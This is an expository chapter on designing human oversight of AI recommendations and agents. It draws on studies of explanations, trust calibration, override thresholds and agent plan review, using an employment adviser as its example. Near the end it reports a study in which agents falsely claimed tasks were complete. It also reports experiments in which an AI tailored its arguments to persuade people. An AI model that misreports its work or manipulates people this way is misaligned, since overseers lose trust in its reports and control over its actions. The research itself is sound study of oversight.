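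Models of situation awareness help to check that an explanation leaves nothing out. The engineer Mica Endsley's model, which many designers of cockpits and control rooms use, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. For the would-be laboratory technician, the adviser first has to notice the two-year absence and the evening classes. She then has to understand that the 20% prediction is below the service's 25% threshold but doesn't account for the classes. Finally, she has to anticipate what will probably happen to the client with and without the course, and how much money paying for it would leave for others. A feature attribution helps with the first two levels at most.

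### A specification for the caseworker

Applied to the caseworker, these methods yield a specification like this one:

| When | What to show | In what detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interview | The recorded facts and their dates, and the facts the model lacks that could matter for this client | One screen, with two or three questions to ask |
| When she decides | The recommendation, the rule and priority behind it, the factors that counted most, and any known weakness of the model for clients like this one | A sentence for each, with figures where they exist |
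| If she doubts the result | The effect of correcting a recorded fact, and similar past cases | Only on request |
| When she tells the client | The actual reasons for the decision and how to contest it | A short paragraph that she can edit |
| Every few months | Changes to the model or the priorities, and how earlier cases turned out | A short briefing |

A manager needs much less information about individual clients. She has to choose software, budgets and rules, so she needs results by office and group, the direction of overrides, and forecasts of what would happen under other policies. An auditor has to reconstruct other people's decisions. He needs the model version, the inputs, the recommendation, the final decision, the recorded reason and an exact copy of what the caseworker saw.

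The specification comes from reasoning about the job, and a service would still have to test it. The service could simply give caseworkers old files containing known problems and see which problems they miss. If they consistently overlook out-of-date health entries, for example, the dates may need to be more prominent.

### Adjusting to expertise

A single "beginner" or "expert" setting would serve users badly, because someone can know the job well without knowing the software, or the reverse. An adviser with 20 years' experience doesn't need to be told that employers dislike career gaps, but she may not know that the model divides education into only three levels. A newly hired statistician might have the opposite needs.

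The same information can also affect people differently. In Holstein and colleagues' house price experiment, the single notice increased errors among less experienced participants.

Explanations can help less experienced people by anticipating their mistakes. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built software that predicts what an average person would choose and explains only the difference between that and the AI's choice. Suppose new advisers at an employment service usually choose a work placement for clients like the would-be technician, but the software recommends the course. The software might explain that a placement would give her recent experience sooner, but that local laboratories hire only people with a certificate.

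In an experiment with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional clients, these explanations improved later unaided decisions more than ordinary explanations did. Decisions made with the AI's help were no less accurate. However, explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with a randomly selected alternative did almost as well, and the difference was only marginally significant. The gain may have come partly from seeing any comparison. The experiment measured only short-term learning.

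### How adaptive software chooses an explanation

Adaptive software changes what it shows from case to case. It needs a model of the user, an estimate of how much each display would help her, and a rule for choosing between displays. A simple rule is

d* = arg max over d of [ P(right decision, given display d, this user and this case) − c(d) ]

Here d is a display, and c(d) is the time and effort it takes, converted into the same units as accuracy. Suppose a new adviser would be right 70% of the time with a bare recommendation, 72% with a list of factors and 78% with similar past cases. If c(d) is 0, 1 and 3 percentage points respectively, subtracting it leaves 70, 71 and 75, so the software shows the past cases. For an experienced adviser who would be right 80% of the time with any of the three, it shows only the recommendation.

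The user model can be a single number or something much richer. *Rules or Weights?*, a 2026 paper on how people use explanations, simulates a person who chooses the reasoning strategy that best balances accuracy and speed.

The benefit for a particular person is hard to estimate. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, describe a system that starts with no information about a person. It tries different forms of support, records her errors and increasingly chooses the form with the lowest estimated error for each kind of case. They tested it with 80 people on image and knowledge questions, where the system could learn the right answer immediately.

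An employment adviser would provide far less data. A conventional statistical test would need about 290 cases with each display to reliably detect that one of them reduces her error rate from 30% to 20%. If she sees 40 returning carers a year, collecting all 580 cases would take more than 14 years. Pooling data from many advisers would be faster, but it would mostly show what suits the average adviser.

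### An algorithm that responds to trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested a simple algorithm that models the user with one number, their trust in the AI. In an initial study, people with low trust rejected more correct advice, and people with high trust accepted more wrong advice. Doctors, for example, accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

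The combined version of the algorithm worked as follows:

1. The person answers a question alone.
2. The AI gives its answer and its confidence. If the person's last trust rating was 4 or below out of 10, the software adds an explanation supporting the answer. If the rating was 9 or 10, it adds reasons why the answer might be wrong. Otherwise it adds nothing.
3. The person makes a final choice, learns the right answer and rates her trust again.

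In controlled experiments, members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI. Each person did this 30 times. When trust was low, explanations supporting the advice reduced rejection of correct advice by 13 to 31%. When trust was high, reasons to doubt the advice reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23%. Showing supporting explanations every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

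Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated AI with a small language model and compared two groups of 30 people on the science questions. The figures cover cases where the person and the model initially disagreed.

| Measure | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
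| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These effects are substantial, because the algorithm improved both kinds of decision. But the explanations may not account for all of them. People who got a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, and in a separate test, a 10-second pause without any explanation also made people less likely to accept wrong advice when their trust was high. Explanations can also change people's trust, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may have come from different kinds of people.

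The algorithm would be harder to use in an employment service. It needs users to rate their trust after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust well from behaviour. Their best estimate correlated only at about 0.5 with people's own ratings, and none of their methods reliably detected very low or very high trust. Advisers also rarely learn the right answer after a case. An adviser in a hurry would soon learn that a rating of 7 gives her the shortest screen, so her ratings might not reflect her trust.

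### Whether personal traits predict what helps

Instead of collecting all those ratings, a service could try giving each adviser a personality questionnaire once. One promising trait to measure is need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) let people click a button to see an AI's advice. People with a high need for cognition clicked it 52% of the time, compared with 21% for those with a low one. Anything every adviser must know should therefore be on the main screen.

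The researchers used data from 142 people to train an algorithm that chose among no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and help on request. Its user model included need for cognition and earlier performance. They trained one version to maximise immediate accuracy and another to maximise what people learned, then tested them in experiments with 316 and 964 people.

In both experiments, people who used the accuracy version made more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. But the software had information about when the AI was wrong and often withheld the AI's advice in those cases, which no real service could do so reliably. The displays the algorithm selected for accuracy did not differ significantly with people's need for cognition.

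People's need for cognition did make a difference to the displays selected for learning. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning version than with the accuracy version, but the larger second experiment did not reproduce this result. Knowing the trait helped predict who would ask for advice, but had little proven use for deciding what to show.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give to sick aliens. How often someone followed wrong advice in the first half of a session predicted how often they would do so in the second half. It was a better predictor than need for cognition or the five standard personality traits, which showed only marginal correlations with this tendency.

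Traits may matter more for which explanations people like. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked members of the public to rate six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. The ratings varied with the person and the context, and no style was best for everyone. However, participants did not make the decisions themselves, and an adviser who does may prefer an explanation that doesn't help her.

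A service that wants to tailor explanations to individual advisers would therefore learn more from testing them on old cases with known answers than from a personality test. The cases would show which advisers accept wrong recommendations and which reject right ones. But the puzzle experiments lasted only one session, so they don't show that the tendency lasts for months.

### Explanation by conversation

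A language model seems able to tailor explanations without a user model, because the overseer can ask for what she wants to know. In a test of this idea by He and colleagues, 306 people each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. Another could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat, and one group's chat also compared the AI's reasons with the features the person had considered most important. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4.

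| Support | Average session | Wrong first answers changed after correct advice | Right first answers kept after wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 22 minutes | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 52 minutes | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat with comparison | 45 minutes | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language model | 62 minutes | 48% | 11% | 63% |

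The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. The explanations mostly made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong, and the language model's users were the least likely to keep a right answer.

According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved people's understanding, but in the main test, understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. People who used the language model were significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations at identifying which features mattered most to the AI. He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers gave people an illusion of understanding. A newer model might explain the calculations more accurately, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But more fluent answers could also strengthen the illusion.

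Conversation also depends on the overseer knowing what to ask. If the technician's adviser doesn't suspect that the model lacks data on evening classes, she may ask ten questions about the score without finding out. A conversational tool would therefore work better alongside the caseworker's standard screen than in place of it.

### Overload, different screens and harder audits

The language model group in the loan experiment took 40 minutes longer than the group with only a prediction, or four extra minutes for each application. Participants spent some of that time learning to use the tool and answering questionnaires. Even so, an adviser with short appointments would have less time to listen to the client, who may know facts that the software lacks.

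Individual tailoring can also lead to unequal treatment. Suppose two clients have identical files. One client's adviser has rated her trust in the software at 4 and is shown reasons to follow the recommendation, while the other client's adviser has rated hers at 9 and is shown reasons to doubt it. The clients could get different decisions because of their advisers' ratings. Two advisers who discussed the same case might not realise that they had seen different information.

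A service can limit this by giving everyone in the same role the same core information: the recommendation, the recorded facts, the service's priorities and the model's known weaknesses. Only the additional help would vary. This would make tailoring less powerful, but no adviser would miss a relevant fact because the software had predicted that she didn't need it.

Auditors would also have more to check. If women start getting fewer courses, the cause could be the model, the advisers or a change in what the advisers see. An auditor can inspect a fixed rule with two trust thresholds fairly easily. Software that learns separately about each of 200 advisers has in effect 200 rules, all of which may change after every case. The service would have to store each display and the data that led the software to choose it. Some of that data would describe the advisers' trust, mistakes or personalities,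 and they may reasonably not want their employer to collect it.

### Telling persuasion from help

An explanation fitted to what persuades someone can raise agreement without raising accuracy, and the person may not notice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three comparable shares, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. It used the same evidence for everyone, but for half of the participants it fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values.

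This tailoring increased the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved rankings towards the AI's. People felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as significantly more correct or trustworthy. Matching the AI's manner of speaking to their personality had no reliable effect on their rankings. No ranking was objectively correct, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions got worse.

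An employment service can't detect this kind of influence by asking advisers whether they trust the software or find the explanations useful. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares conversation with a graphical display in industrial tasks using people's stated willingness to rely on a system, but that measure can't detect the influence either. The evaluator needs to know what people decide when the software is right and when it is wrong.

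*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four possible results when a person initially disagrees with the AI and one of them is right. She can switch to the AI's answer or keep her own, and either choice can be right or wrong. The paper excludes cases where they agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgment.

Suppose advisers disagree with the software in 100 yes-or-no cases, and the software is right in 60 of them.

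| Display | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Persuasive explanation | 45 of 60 | 35 of 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Informative explanation | 45 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 60 | 70 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement from 50 cases to 80 but leaves accuracy unchanged. If the software were right more often, the explanation would raise accuracy too, but the advisers would be no better at recognising mistakes. An evaluator therefore has to report results separately for cases where the software is right and cases where it is wrong.

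*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a study with real participants in which explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A reader who saw only the overall measure might have concluded that explanations helped people spot errors.

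A service could run such a test on old cases before it introduces a tailored explanation. It would randomly assign advisers to the tailored version or a standard one and include enough wrong recommendations to measure how often advisers catch them. Where the right answer depends on priorities, the people responsible for the policy would have to decide each test case in advance. Otherwise the evaluator could only compare advisers' decisions with the software's recommendations, and any explanation that persuaded advisers to agree with the software would seem to improve their decisions.

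## Deciding when to override, and having the means to

An adviser who doubts a recommendation has to decide whether her doubt is strong enough to act on. She will overturn many good recommendations if she overrides at the first sign of trouble, but let most of the bad ones through if she waits until she is certain. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this choice with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. Here, the signal is an error in the recommendation.

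### Sensitivity and threshold

Each yes-or-no recommendation that an overseer reviews has one of four results.

| | She overrides | She accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The recommendation is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. An adviser corrects 7 of them but also overturns 9 of the 90 right ones. Her hit rate is 70% and her false alarm rate is only 10%, yet accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. Right recommendations are so much more common that overturning even 10% of them adds more errors than she corrects.

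The theory separates two things that produce these rates. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence of an error she needs before she acts. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the standard formulas:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

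Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For this adviser, d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, and c is about 0.4. Someone who couldn't tell right from wrong recommendations at all would have a d′ of zero. A higher c means she demands more evidence before overriding. Better information about clients or the model can raise her sensitivity (d′), but her threshold (c) can change without her learning anything new about a client.

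Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair recommendations, but this requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. The adviser who restored the 60–40 split between men and women was extremely sensitive to departures from past outcomes. By her service's standard of equal rates, all 20 of her corrections were false alarms.

### Where the threshold should be

Let p be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, given everything the adviser knows. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Accepting the recommendation has an expected cost of p × M, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. She should therefore override when

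p / (1 − p) > F / M

Before she looks at the client, the odds of an error depend on the base rate b, the share of such recommendations that are wrong. What she then learns multiplies those odds by the strength of her evidence, meaning how many times more common that evidence is when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. The rule becomes

strength of evidence > (F / M) × (1 − b) / b

The table applies this to a service that considers a missed opportunity three times as bad as a wasted course.

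| Recommendation | Share that are wrong | Evidence needed to override |
|---|---|---|
| Any, if both errors were equally bad | 10% | More than 9 |
| Refuse the course | 10% | More than 3 |
| Pay for the course | 10% | More than 27 |
| Refuse the course to someone returning from family care | 50% | More than ⅓ |

Suppose that 60% of wrongly refused clients have recently studied in their own time, compared with 12% of rightly refused ones. Evening classes then have a strength of 5, which is enough to override an ordinary refusal but wouldn't be if the two errors were equally bad. In the last row the default reverses, so the adviser should pay if the budget allows, unless she has fairly strong evidence that the refusal is right.

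An adviser needs the base rate and the costs to set her threshold properly, and neither is in the client's file. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for more guidance on when to override, and these two figures would be a good start. Few advisers will do the arithmetic during an interview, so the service could do it for them and tell them that one solid new fact is enough to overturn a refusal, but that overturning an approval takes overwhelming evidence.

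Changing the threshold alone can make a large difference. If the adviser with the 88% result overrode only when her evidence was stronger than 9, she would correct about 4 of the wrong recommendations and overturn 1 or 2 of the right ones. Without learning anything more about her clients, she would raise accuracy to about 92%, assuming that the evidence follows normal curves.

Her original threshold might still be defensible. If all 100 recommendations were refusals, her 7 corrections would be worth 21 courses to the service and her 9 false alarms would waste 9 courses. The service would have a net gain equivalent to 12 courses even though accuracy fell.

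Advisers should have a higher threshold for overriding more accurate software. With the same hit and false alarm rates, an adviser overseeing a system that is right 99% of the time would bring accuracy down to about 90%. A service that upgrades its model therefore needs to tell its advisers the new error rate, or those who keep their old threshold will do more harm than before.

### What has to be in place

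Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening in it. These five preconditions are a more practical version of the Sterz conditions, and each can fail separately, as in the case of the would-be laboratory technician.

| Precondition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | The relevant facts reach the overseer in time | The college confirms the evening classes a week after the decision |
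| She detects it | She notices the facts that matter | The confirmation is on the fourth screen of a file she has two minutes to read |
| She interprets it correctly | She judges what the facts imply about the recommendation | She assumes that the score already counts the classes |
| She is capable of acting | She has the authority, skill and willingness, and knows who else is acting | She has permission to override but expects her manager to object |
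| An intervention is feasible | A suitable action exists and is worth its cost at that moment | Enrolment for the course closed yesterday |

All five failures would leave the same record, an accepted recommendation. A manager who sees only that record might buy a better explanation tool, which could help with the first three problems but not with a hostile superior or a closed course. Asking advisers to talk through a few cases would probably find the problem faster.

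Gaube and colleagues also describe three kinds of success, each more demanding than the last. In the first, a person takes over when the system fails. In the second, she identifies the system's errors and decides whether to override them. In the third, synergy, she corrects errors and leaves good output alone, so that person and system together do better than either alone. The adviser who corrected 7 errors and introduced 9 had some success of the second kind but did not achieve synergy, because the final decisions were worse than the system's own.

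### Rules for overriding

Organisations can also regulate overrides directly, and each kind of rule affects the threshold in a different way.

| Rule | Effect on the overseer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | She sets her own threshold | Clients with identical files may get different decisions |
| Quota | She becomes stricter as her allowance runs out | The allowance ignores which cases are wrong |
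| Written reasons | She needs a reason that she can defend | If only overrides require one, accepting is less work |
| Second review | Somebody else checks her overrides | Nobody checks the errors she accepted |
| Escalation | She can pass on a case she is unsure about | Specialists may become a bottleneck |

The adviser in the example sees clients one at a time, so with a quota of five overrides per 100 cases, she may use up her overrides too early or save them for a case that never comes. The quota would suit her almost perfectly if she could see all 100 cases before picking the five with the strongest evidence. An office with many returning carers would also need far more overrides than one with few.

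A second review can remove many false alarms with little extra work. Suppose a colleague checks the adviser's 16 overrides, confirms 6 of the 7 good ones and lets through 3 of the 9 bad ones. Accuracy rises to 93%. The 3 errors that the adviser never noticed remain, so the colleague should also check a sample of the recommendations the adviser accepted.

Some of the best field data come from courts, mostly from systems that leave judges free to decide. In parts of the United States, judges deciding whether to release someone before trial can see a score for the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment with one such scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges who received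 this tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. These judges' false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of a control group.

The same review discusses a 2019 meta-analysis that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. More than half of the studies behind it had a serious risk of bias, so its authors rated the evidence as weak.

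Averages may hide large differences between judges. In one study the review covers, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating conditions or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was not a very good predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, but the result supports asking judges for written reasons. If a weak reason such as an address kept appearing in the records, a court could tell its judges to stop using it, whereas a quota would only limit how often they used it.

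Overrides can also affect groups differently. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites research suggesting that when judges override risk tools, they more often favour white defendants and punish Black and Latinx ones. To check this, a court needs hit and false alarm rates for each group.

Outside the courts, override rates range from 5% for the Spanish police to 34% for Allegheny County's call workers, who did not screen in that share of "mandatory" reports. Only the Allegheny figure comes with a separate override rate for mistaken labels, 43%, which suggests that the workers were somewhat better than chance at spotting them.

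### Time, workload and stakes

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops in which experts in psychology or computer science tried checking an AI's grading before being asked what would improve the work. They had 20 minutes to check the grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was prone to make, concentrate on borderline marks, or choose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

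The last of these is probably a poor way to find errors, though it may be pleasant. As with the returning carers, an overseer who doesn't have time to check every case does better to check those where errors are likely, if the organisation tells her which they are.

The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. The workshops are good evidence of how oversight work feels, but they involved only four groups of three people and were not designed to compare finished tools.

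Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn careful review into routine acceptance. In his own research, software that gave people direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time, and people then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. Requiring paperwork only for overrides can also lead to routine acceptance, even if no one's beliefs change, because it gives an adviser a personal reason to raise her threshold for overriding.

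Raising the stakes does not reliably help people decide when to override an AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in images of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Some read that the disease was mild and they could lose a £1.50 bonus, while others read that it was life-threatening and they could lose £4.50. The high-stakes group took longer over decisions made with the AI, but they were no more accurate and accepted more of its wrong diagnoses.

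In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a decision were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI disagreed. In the high-stakes group, Johnson's estimates imply that this advantage almost disappeared. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI when they find it hard to check their own judgment. The study was small, and losing a few pounds is very different from endangering a patient. Still, an employer who responds to errors by reminding overseers of the stakes may slow their decisions without improving them.

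### Making people think first

The order in which an overseer sees information can also affect her threshold. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them misleading. One group worked alone. Three groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

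Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Compared with people working alone, their threshold c was 0.19 lower with the bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with the explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone.

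If people had been judging whether somebody had committed fraud, a lower threshold would have meant more false accusations at the same overall accuracy. Knowing more about the task made people more sensitive but did not change their thresholds. Exploring the evidence themselves kept people's thresholds stable but took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation.

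Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect several ways to make people think before they agree. An overseer can record her own decision before she sees the software's, or choose whether and when to see it. At important moments the screen can show her a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Johnson cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which prompts of this kind reduced over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may like such systems less, so a service that chooses software by user satisfaction could reject the more useful design.

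They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. An adviser who never assesses a client unaided may gradually lose the skill to notice a bad recommendation. They base their argument on other people's research and did not test these measures together.

One of their suggestions is to plant known errors among the recommendations and see whether advisers catch them, which would let a service measure hit rates directly. The planted set would have to include correct recommendations too, because otherwise an adviser who overrode everything would get a perfect score. It would also have to be fairly large, because an adviser who catches 7 of 10 planted errors could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Someone must also stop any missed error before it reaches a client.

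Other warning signs are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or an overseer may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A falling override rate could mean the overseer is tired or the software has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing any better.

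### Reviewing an agent's plan

Some newer systems, called agents, plan and carry out a series of steps to reach a goal instead of recommending one decision. An employment service might use an agent to read new files, request documents, book interviews and reserve places on courses. If the agent took 40 steps for each of 200 clients, an overseer who had to approve every step would make 8,000 approvals, which would take more than 33 hours at 15 seconds each.

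Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) notes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers it impossible for people to approve every action in long and complex chains. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and give fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable.

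One such point is before the work begins. In Plan Mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the agent first shows the steps it plans to take. The user can edit the plan, and the agent doesn't start until she approves it. She can still step in later. If the employment agent plans to refuse a course, send the letter and close the file, an adviser might add an interview before the refusal. She makes one judgment about the strategy instead of 40 about details, while the strategy is still easy to change.

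A plan can also leave important choices open. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent checks a plan for unresolved choices before executing it, and asks the user about any important ones before starting work that depends on them. If the plan says only "offer suitable training", the agent would have to ask whether the client's long-term prospects matter more than a quick start.

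*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. An adviser may be right to approve "Reserve a place on the spring course", but the agent could still enter the wrong year. If the agent sends a refusal letter before asking her, she learns of the decision but has no control over it. The service could therefore require a separate approval for steps that are hard to undo.

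People may also trust a plan too much. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025. The developers put considerable effort into planning with their agents but rarely watched them work. When reviewing the results, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Most of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and agents have changed since then. But the shortcut is tempting with any agent, because a plan is much quicker to read than a log of the agent's actions.

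An overseer who reviews plans one by one can also miss a harmful pattern across many of them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern but could not see it in any single refusal.

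Their proposal, anticipatory oversight, covers everything the agent does, not just one plan. Before the agent starts, the person responsible sets out its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand back control. Afterwards she inspects what it did across many cases and revises these instructions. An employment service might tell its agent to book interviews but never to refuse anyone a course. After a month, the service might find that the agent had booked parents into early morning interviews, which they then missed, and add a rule about school hours.

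This account is philosophical and has not been tested as a method. It depends on the agent following its instructions and on its records being accurate. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying system showed they were not. They conclude that an organisation that cannot yet inspect and correct a high-risk agent in this way should postpone using it rather than lower the standard.
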